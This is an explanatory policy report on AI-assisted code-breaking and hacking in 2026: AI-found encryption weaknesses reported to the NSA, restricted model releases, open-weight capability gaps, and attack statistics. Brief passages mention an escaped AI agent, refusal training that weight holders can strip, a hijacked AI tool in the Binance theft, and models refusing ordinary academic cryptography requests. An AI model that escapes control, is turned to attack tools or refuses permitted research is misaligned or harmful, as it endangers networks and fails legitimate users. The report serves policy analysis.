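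Washington can use the incident channel and still compete with China for the lead in AI. Alerts may reveal some technical details, but the channel doesn't otherwise weaken the American lead, and even a government that intends to win the race benefits if its rival doesn't mistake an escaped agent for an attack. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism is easily within reach, but he doubted that it would change the competition much and saw it as an open question whether the governments would use it well.

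Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive. Test cases would fit that description. Officials from both countries could separately decide which of ten invented incidents deserve an alert, then compare their answers. They could then send a practice alert at three in the morning and see how long the other side takes to reply.

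## The encryption findings reported to the US government in 2026

By September, when American officials were proposing an incident channel to Beijing, Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly begun telling the US government that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The officials feared that China would steal these findings. The NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause research on this topic, whereas governments in the earlier cases had tried to restrict a model or its users. In December, the NSA also urged the operators of classified networks to replace older encryption sooner.

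### What the mathematics protects

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line others can read. Each owner has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that stays hidden. When a browser connects to a bank, the two sides use public-key methods to agree on a temporary secret, then scramble the rest of their communication with a faster cipher, usually AES. The bank also signs data with its private key, which proves to the browser that it has reached the real bank. Phones and cars check software updates with similar signatures.

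The owner computes the public key from the private key with a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the owner multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. If the primes are 61 and 53, the product is 3,233, and anyone can find the primes in seconds. The product in a modern RSA key usually has 617 digits, and no published method can factor it in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which has replaced RSA in many products, relies on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" and that AI-powered mathematics might break it.

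A mathematical weakness is a shortcut through the hard problem, and it may be too small to help an attacker. Breaking a common elliptic-curve key takes about 2^128 steps by the best published method, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. A hypothetical shortcut that made the attack a billion times faster would reduce that to about 11,000 years. A second hypothetical shortcut that made it a million times faster again would reduce it to four days. Researchers who had found only the first would have found a serious weakness but still be unable to read anyone's messages. According to VandeHei, the companies were in a similar position, in that they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

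A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, has published post-quantum standards based on other problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Most of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The companies said their findings do not affect the new standards because the standards use different mathematics.

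Anthropic also published cryptographic research that both companies said was unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported to the government. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published further results on lattices, including a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser judged that this attack would need "astronomical" resources to threaten any system in use, and that the work did not improve attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods.

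### From private reports to a public warning

The official record is a few short statements from December. Nearly everything about the months before comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. In the main company document, a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them to the US government. The most detailed anonymous account is a Reuters story based on two sources, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

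| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that they are making faster progress than expected | Unnamed sources (VandeHei) |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source (Geo News) |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources (Geo News) |
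| 2 December | The NSA urges faster migration, and three US agencies confirm that AI companies have disclosed discoveries | Official statements |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Joint statement |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing AI | Public denial |

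The NSA warned on 2 December that the discoveries, together with quantum computers, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said on the same day that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible because a weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years matters a great deal to an agency that must keep secrets for thirty, even if it is no emergency for an online shop.

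The NSA's instructions applied to national security systems, which carry classified and military information. The agency told operators to list everything that depends on vulnerable encryption, decide what to replace first, and require quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases. Operators were also to ensure that equipment has enough memory and processing power for later changes of algorithm. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA also told them to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites widely use. A deadline for the NSA's list of approved algorithms was already set for 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

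Eight technology companies backed the warning the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The NSA had gone public sooner than the companies anticipated, according to VandeHei. It did not identify the weak algorithms, and Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply. Rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA were already circulating. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traced much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells" and predicted that some new algorithms would break encryption already in use. The joint statement three days later was partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)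 described it as coordinated with the administration.

### Where the accounts conflict

It is unclear how fully the companies paused. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so at the NSA's request, while VandeHei wrote that it was "unclear if all did". In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They defended testing their models' code-breaking ability before release and agreed with Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company could stop looking for new attacks and still run such tests, so the statement is consistent with a pause. But these remarks read like a complaint about a request the companies could not openly discuss.

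Grubbs (2026) recounts in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the NSA denied seeking to slow technological progress and said its work with the companies was meant to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. This denial is also inconclusive, because the agency could have made it truthfully even if it had asked three companies to stop one line of research for a few months.

The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said that how companies conduct such research, and "who sees what when", was a decision that the government "correctly has decided they get to make." He did not mention a pause, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials had only offered advice on security.

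The reported dates don't quite match. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's pause began in October. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays the New York Times' account that the request came "in recent weeks". The companies could clear this up but have chosen not to publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders also can't verify that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

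Nobody has officially said which encryption is weaker than people thought. According to Grubbs, The New York Times on 7 December identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. This is plausible because the recommended remedy replaces both elliptic curves and RSA, but neither company has confirmed it.

### What the companies restricted

Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted who could see the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods. They did not say how many employees still had access to the work. According to Faisal's summary of the New York Times report, the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

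The NSA is considering stricter rules for AI industry staff who do sensitive cryptography research, according to Reuters' sources. These staff would need US security clearances, and the agency would see significant findings first. American developers employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified those results. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended these as formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

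Both companies also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic changed its usage policy to bar customers from using Claude to build such attacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*. The ban, as quoted by Grubbs, also covers solving the mathematical problems that the encryption relies on and attacking post-quantum algorithms. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code.

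The ban applies even to members of the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic lets vetted defenders write exploits and attack tools. A bank's security team can therefore get help breaking into its own network but not testing the mathematics of the encryption it relies on. Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions with its Opus models. That figure is small mainly because few customers do this kind of research, so it is a poor measure of the effect on those who do. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters may block permitted work in number theory and complexity theory. Grubbs, a cryptographer, had already heard from colleagues that the models were refusing their ordinary academic requests.

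### Disclosing a flaw that has no vendor

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch, often 90 days. The finder publishes the details once the patch is released or the deadline passes. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and users can fix the flaw by installing one update. Anthropic follows roughly this process for the flaws it finds in open-source software.

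No single company can patch a mathematical weakness. Software libraries have to add the replacement algorithm, and a browser and a server can use it together only if both support it. Organisations then have to find every place where they still use the old one. The NSA warned that the code a device uses to check whether its software is genuine may be impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Few hospitals or water companies have comparable engineering staff.

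Migration also cannot protect messages already recorded. If a spy agency stored a diplomat's encrypted traffic in 2025, it can read that traffic once it learns a good enough attack, even if the embassy has since changed its encryption. Keeping the attack secret can therefore be useful long after everyone has migrated, whereas the details of an ordinary flaw become mostly harmless once users install the patch.

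Developers disclosed four sets of AI-assisted cryptography findings in the second half of 2026, and how much they published depended on who would be exposed.

| Finding | Systems at risk | What the finder made public |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and a shortened version of AES (Anthropic, July) | No production systems | A detailed description of both attacks |
| 1024-bit RSA (Google DeepMind, early November) | Old equipment | The two weaknesses and the type of key they concern |
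| Lattices (Anthropic, 30 November) | None without quantum computers far beyond today's | Research papers |
| Undisclosed weaknesses (Anthropic and OpenAI, December) | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Only that they exist and leave the post-quantum standards unaffected |

Google DeepMind's announcement is the most useful contrast. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, November 2026) reported that AI agents guided by human experts found the weaknesses within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Google could disclose this much because the remedy had existed for years. US standards had called for government agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013, and anyone still using them could switch to longer ones. The owners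 of the systems in the December case also have a published replacement, but most have not finished installing it.

Anthropic shared the results of its lattice papers privately in November before publishing them. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) uses the episode to argue that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting a few weeks lets experts establish whether a mathematical advance threatens any real system, which headlines about broken encryption usually don't make clear.

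Secrecy makes the findings hard to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a full attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK, for example, runs in a few hours. A partial speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify, because even a computer-checked proof needs human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. If the December weaknesses are partial speed-ups, the companies can't demonstrate them by breaking a test key, and independent cryptographers would have to see the method to check them.

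### Who else was told

The joint statement names only the US government as a recipient. There is no public sign that the US government or the companies told allied governments before 2 December, though Five Eyes partners may have learned of the findings through intelligence channels without leaving a public trace. All eight companies that endorsed the warning are American, and their endorsement doesn't show that the other six knew the details. There is also no public sign that a developer outside the United States, such as Mistral or Moonshot, received a private warning.

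CAISI, which is part of the standards body NIST, reportedly received the companies' reports alongside the NSA, so at least part of NIST knew of the findings. But NIST's cryptographers may not have seen the reports, and NIST did not comment publicly until the day after the NSA's warning. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST should speak for the government on this subject and that officials should brief cryptographers and let them talk. NIST has a better claim to be trusted than the NSA because it sets civilian standards and does not collect foreign intelligence.

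Soghoian also thinks the government's usual procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, leans towards secrecy. Under it, agencies weigh the benefit of keeping a flaw for spying against the benefit of getting it fixed. The NSA's warning is some evidence that the agency did not want only to exploit the weaknesses. If it had, it would probably not have urged everyone to replace the encryption, although it could still hope to read older traffic.

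### Whether a pause can work

The best argument for a pause is that spies can't steal results that nobody has produced. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would use the American work to make progress on breaking encryption. Companies had also scored very poorly on protecting their model weights in 2025, and there is no quick fix if the details leak. On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than a pause and proposed that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories.

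Goldwasser (2026) accepts part of this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supporting careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She distinguishes caution in publishing from slowing research. She argues that people trust encryption because experts have publicly tried to break it for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories".

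The reported figures support her. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese developers are working on the same problems and that gap holds for cryptography, a pause that began in October would erase the American lead by about January. The models also still exist during a pause, so a spy who stole one could continue the research. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

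The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. Grubbs fears that the new restrictions could give the NSA the control it did not win then, by denying independent researchers their best tools. That outcome is not imminent, because the proposed rules may never take effect and researchers can still use other models. The more immediate problem is testing the post-quantum algorithms that governments are telling everyone to adopt. Researchers need to attack these algorithms to find out whether they are safe. Mythos Preview helped expose the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on the algorithm. Anthropic's new policy bars outside researchers from using Claude to look for a similar weakness in the standards that banks and governments are now adopting.

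## Whether restriction has delayed or reduced attacks

The pause on encryption research reportedly set Anthropic back nearly two months. Nobody knows how long, if at all, it delayed people who want to break encryption. With most restrictions on AI-enabled hacking, the burden on developers and defenders is likewise fairly visible, but the effect on attackers is not. Researchers can measure three outcomes, at least roughly: how long a restricted capability stays out of general reach, whether defenders use that time, and whether recorded attacks change. The evidence is good on the first, patchy on the second, and too weak on the third to show an effect in either direction.

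### What would count as evidence

| Outcome | How to measure it | What would suggest that coordination caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days from a restricted launch until a public or open-weight model matches it on the same test | The gap grows after restrictions begin, or a developer holds back a finished model because of an agreement |
| Use of the delay | Share of known flaws repaired before the match | Organisations with early access repair flaws faster than similar ones without it |
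| Attacks | Number of attacks, speed of exploitation, money lost | Attackers give up or settle for weaker models, while attacks that need no AI follow their earlier trend |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. If rivals would have needed six months to match a model even had it been released, withholding it did not cause that delay. And if one company withheld a model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the result is little evidence of what agreements between companies achieve.

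### How long Mythos-level hacking stayed out of reach

Most of this comparison uses a shared test, AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones". The comparison measures time from the restricted launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Days elapsed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview, restricted | Finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of 32 steps |
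| 30 April | 23 | GPT-5.5, already public | AISI reports 2 of 10, later updated to 3 of 10 |
| About 27 July | About 111 | Kimi K3, open-weight | 1 of 10, averaging 17 steps |
| 4 November | 211 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | Matches Mythos 5 on newer networks |

GPT-5.5 became the first public model to match Mythos Preview about two weeks after Mythos Preview launched. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. But attackers who could not get past GPT-5.5's safeguards still had to wait until somebody published the weights of an equally good model.

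Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, came close. The Decoder confirmed that Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model finished the network once and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. One success against three is weak evidence of a difference, because two models with the same true success rate of 20% would differ by at least two successes in ten attempts about 40% of the time. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, much closer to Claude Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing, which the best models did on about 20. Kimi K3 therefore gives a lower bound.

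The upper bound comes from its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three networks with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the scores. On the easiest network, Kimi K3.1 Pro took control in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither model took over the hardest network, Zero Energy. Epoch AI found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has very probably caught up with Mythos Preview.

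An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview somewhere between about 111 and 211 days after Preview's launch, or roughly three and a half to seven months. Another Chinese model that AISI didn't test may have matched it before November. No such range is needed for Mythos 5, announced on 9 June, because the same test covers both it and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released 148 days later.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Five months later, another company published the weights of such a model.

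Restriction probably caused little of the delay before rivals caught up. Through most of 2025, when developers sold their best models to anyone, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking. By mid-2026, after the first restricted releases, they were 4 to 7 months behind. The gap might have shrunk further if Chinese developers had been able to copy Mythos Preview's answers, but nobody has shown that.

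Restriction did delay attackers' access to Mythos Preview's abilities. If Anthropic had sold the model in April without safeguards, attackers could have had those abilities three and a half to seven months sooner. The delay would have been only about two weeks compared with selling it with safeguards as good as those on GPT-5.5. The main argument for withholding it anyway is Anthropic's statement at the time that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

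There is even less reason to think that agreements between companies have delayed or reduced attacks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has attributed its restricted releases to the Seoul commitments, and outside reviewers have rated companies poorly on how well they keep such pledges.

### Current estimates of the gap

Other researchers reach similar estimates using different methods. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at general ability, which is a less precise indicator of hacking ability.

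| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General test scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

AISI's range combines results from two kinds of test. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight hacking model, was 4 months behind on short exercises and almost 7 months behind on simulated networks. Open-weight models may learn individual skills sooner than they learn to sustain a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests this weakness is fading, since Kimi K3 recovered from failed approaches and tracked its progress better than GLM-5.2.

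Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But AISI found in December that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" since July, which is a reason to doubt that projection.

Even if open-weight models stay the same distance behind the best models, the danger grows as both improve. A six-month lag mattered much less in 2024, when the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. According to Martin, AISI spent about $42 for each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

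OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, has solved Zero Energy, which Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one will solve it between January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC expects the closed models of late 2026 to have open-weight equivalents in 2027.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing data

Moonshot tried to hold back some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software. It had noticed this ability improving steadily as it trained Kimi K3 further to produce the new model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming content.

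Then it measured the effect, which few developers have done in public. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

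| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot never released the version that scored 90.5%, and the model it did release is far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised Kimi K3's score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

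The cuts look larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The test may also be too easy to show their full effect, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to score higher. But the released model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's results, which suggests the test did not miss a large effect.

This is roughly what one would expect if hacking skill comes mostly from coding skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so Moonshot kept the coding skill that customers pay for, and with it much of what an attacker needs.

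DeepSeek's score shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. The best downloadable model for writing exploits is DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. If Moonshot had released its model without the cuts, the best available score would have been 90.5%. By Moonshot's figures, the cuts lowered the best score available to attackers by 4.8 percentage points, about half as much as they lowered the model's own score. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, each company's restraint would have had more effect.

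AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's account, Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule limits hacking ability only relative to the leading models, so each advance by OpenAI or Anthropic allows Moonshot to release a more capable model without breaking it. The rule also makes no distinction between closed models with safeguards and open models without them, although AISI's testers encountered no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro and did not need to jailbreak it.

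Still, Moonshot voluntarily gave up some performance, published the comparison and stated a rule that others can hold it to. The week before, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have begun filtering before the draft appeared, though it may have known that it was coming. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could bind DeepSeek too.

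Research outside cybersecurity suggests that filtering a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. AISI says that anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they kept their unrelated skills. But filtering only limits what a model memorises, so it is less effective against a user who already has the information.

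That result probably overstates how well the method would work against hacking. A model can do most of its work without the specialised facts that biological weapons depend on, but a programming model needs to understand how code fails. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data before training began, whereas Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws.

### Did defenders use the time?

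On 2 November, two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. Most of the delay had passed before those projects finished the repairs. Companies that own their code did better. According to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, which prevents some flaws from reaching users.

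Repair times for software vulnerabilities were already falling before anyone restricted a model. The German Marshall Fund cites an average drop of about 47% during 2025, as AI scanning spread. A similar drop in 2026 would therefore not prove that giving Glasswing partners early access worked. Testing that would require comparing the partners with similar companies that had no access. A fair comparison would be difficult because Anthropic chose partners whose software mattered most, so they were probably better staffed to begin with.

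Researchers could now test the effect of the delay more directly by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on the April versions of widely used programs, listing the exploitable flaws it finds, and counting how many the makers had fixed by 4 November. Each fixed flaw would be one that the delay plausibly kept from attackers. Nobody appears to have published such a count, which would be more informative than the total number of flaws found.

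### What the attack records show

Most of the available statistics end before Mythos Preview, and they were already getting worse.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally significant incidents handled by Britain's NCSC | 89 in the year to August 2024 | 204 in the year to August 2025 | Covers only incidents that reach the NCSC |
| Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center | $16.6 billion in 2024 | Nearly $21 billion in 2025 | Victims choose whether to report, and most of the money is lost to fraud |
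| Average time from patch to exploitation, from Google's security firm Mandiant | 63 days in 2018–19 | 5 days in 2023, about minus 7 in 2025 | Covers only flaws that someone caught attackers using |
| Exploited flaws attacked by the day of disclosure, from VulnCheck | 23.6% in 2024 | 32.1% in the first half of 2025 | The same |

A negative average means that attackers typically exploited a flaw before a patch existed. Most of the fall happened by 2023, when AI models could not write useful exploits, so better-funded spyware firms and criminal gangs are a more likely cause of that part than AI. If the average falls again in 2026, AI will be one of several possible explanations.

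The FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI, which accounted for about $893 million, or 4%, of the losses reported to it in 2025. These complaints were largely about scams, such as fake investments promoted with cloned voices, which restrictions on exploit-writing would not have prevented. Victims also seldom know whether an attacker used AI. The FBI usually publishes its annual figures in spring, so its first full-year count for the Mythos period should arrive in 2027.

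The evidence for 2026 consists mostly of warnings. In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks, seven months after developers began restricting their best models. Attacks might have risen faster without the restrictions, so the rise doesn't prove that they failed. Attackers' use of illegal resellers is weak evidence that the restrictions hinder them, because someone with easy access to a better model would have less need for a reseller. However, price and anonymity could also explain why attackers use resellers.

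The best-documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks, including the espionage campaign of 2025, come from developers who found the attackers' activity in their own records. A gang that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines leaves the developer no such record. As attackers move to downloaded models, the number of documented AI-enabled attacks could fall even as the actual number rises.

### The Binance theft

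In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, nearly twice the $3.4 billion that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). In November, Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

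The Binance hack may not count as an AI-enabled attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. He said the novelty was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". If he is right, keeping frontier models from North Korea would have made little difference, but tighter limits on what Binance's tool could do might have helped.

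The label matters because this one theft is about seven times the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. Analysts who count it will report a huge rise in AI-enabled crime in 2026, while those who exclude it may report modest growth. Neither total would show much about the effect of restricted releases. Victims also have reasons to blame AI, since an attack by a powerful new tool is less embarrassing than an employee's carelessness. The Record reported that in early December the American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for an outage that had kept its website down for ten days. Analysts need technical evidence for such a claim before they can use it as data.

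### The missing catastrophe

Sceptics point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the public launch of GPT-5.5. At least three things could explain this. The tests may exaggerate what models can do against real networks, which defenders usually monitor. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have worked. Or attackers may have been slow to change methods that were already making them money.

Kimi K3.1 Pro makes it possible to test whether safeguards have been holding attackers back, because it has similar abilities to models with safeguards and did not refuse AISI's requests. If they have, break-ins should rise in the months after 4 November, and rise faster at small, poorly defended organisations than at well-defended ones. Little change by mid-2027 would either support the sceptics or mean that criminals adopt new tools more slowly than developers release them. The comparison will be imperfect because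 DeepSeek's model is also available and defenders are getting better tools too, but it is a clearer test than was possible before November, when every public model at this level had safeguards.

### Whether a few months are worth the cost

The case for restriction requires only that it give software makers time to search their products for flaws before attackers do, not that it stop attackers for good. A flaw that Mozilla repairs in May can't hurt anyone who has installed the update by November. The repair is also permanent, whereas a defender who loses access to a model for a few weeks can make up most of the work later.

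Opponents answer that restrictions burden legitimate users more than attackers. Attackers can use stolen passwords, downloaded models and resold accounts, while a hospital has to prove its identity and wait for access. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, which gives foreign users an alternative that American export controls don't cover. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that nobody has examined for years. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model after the July break-in, which supports the broader argument that defenders need such models.

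The opponents are most persuasive about crude refusals and measures that cut off everyone, like the June export order. They are less persuasive about restricted release as it worked by late 2026, when Anthropic aimed to vet individual defenders within two days. Vetting at that speed is a small burden for most defenders, and delaying attackers by even a few months can outweigh it if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

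How much a delay helps therefore depends on how fast the defender can act. A browser maker that ships fixes within weeks can use nearly all of it. An open-source project with a backlog of several years can use little of it, and would gain more from another paid maintainer than from another month of delay. A water company whose control equipment cannot be updated gains almost nothing unless it uses the time to disconnect that equipment from the internet.
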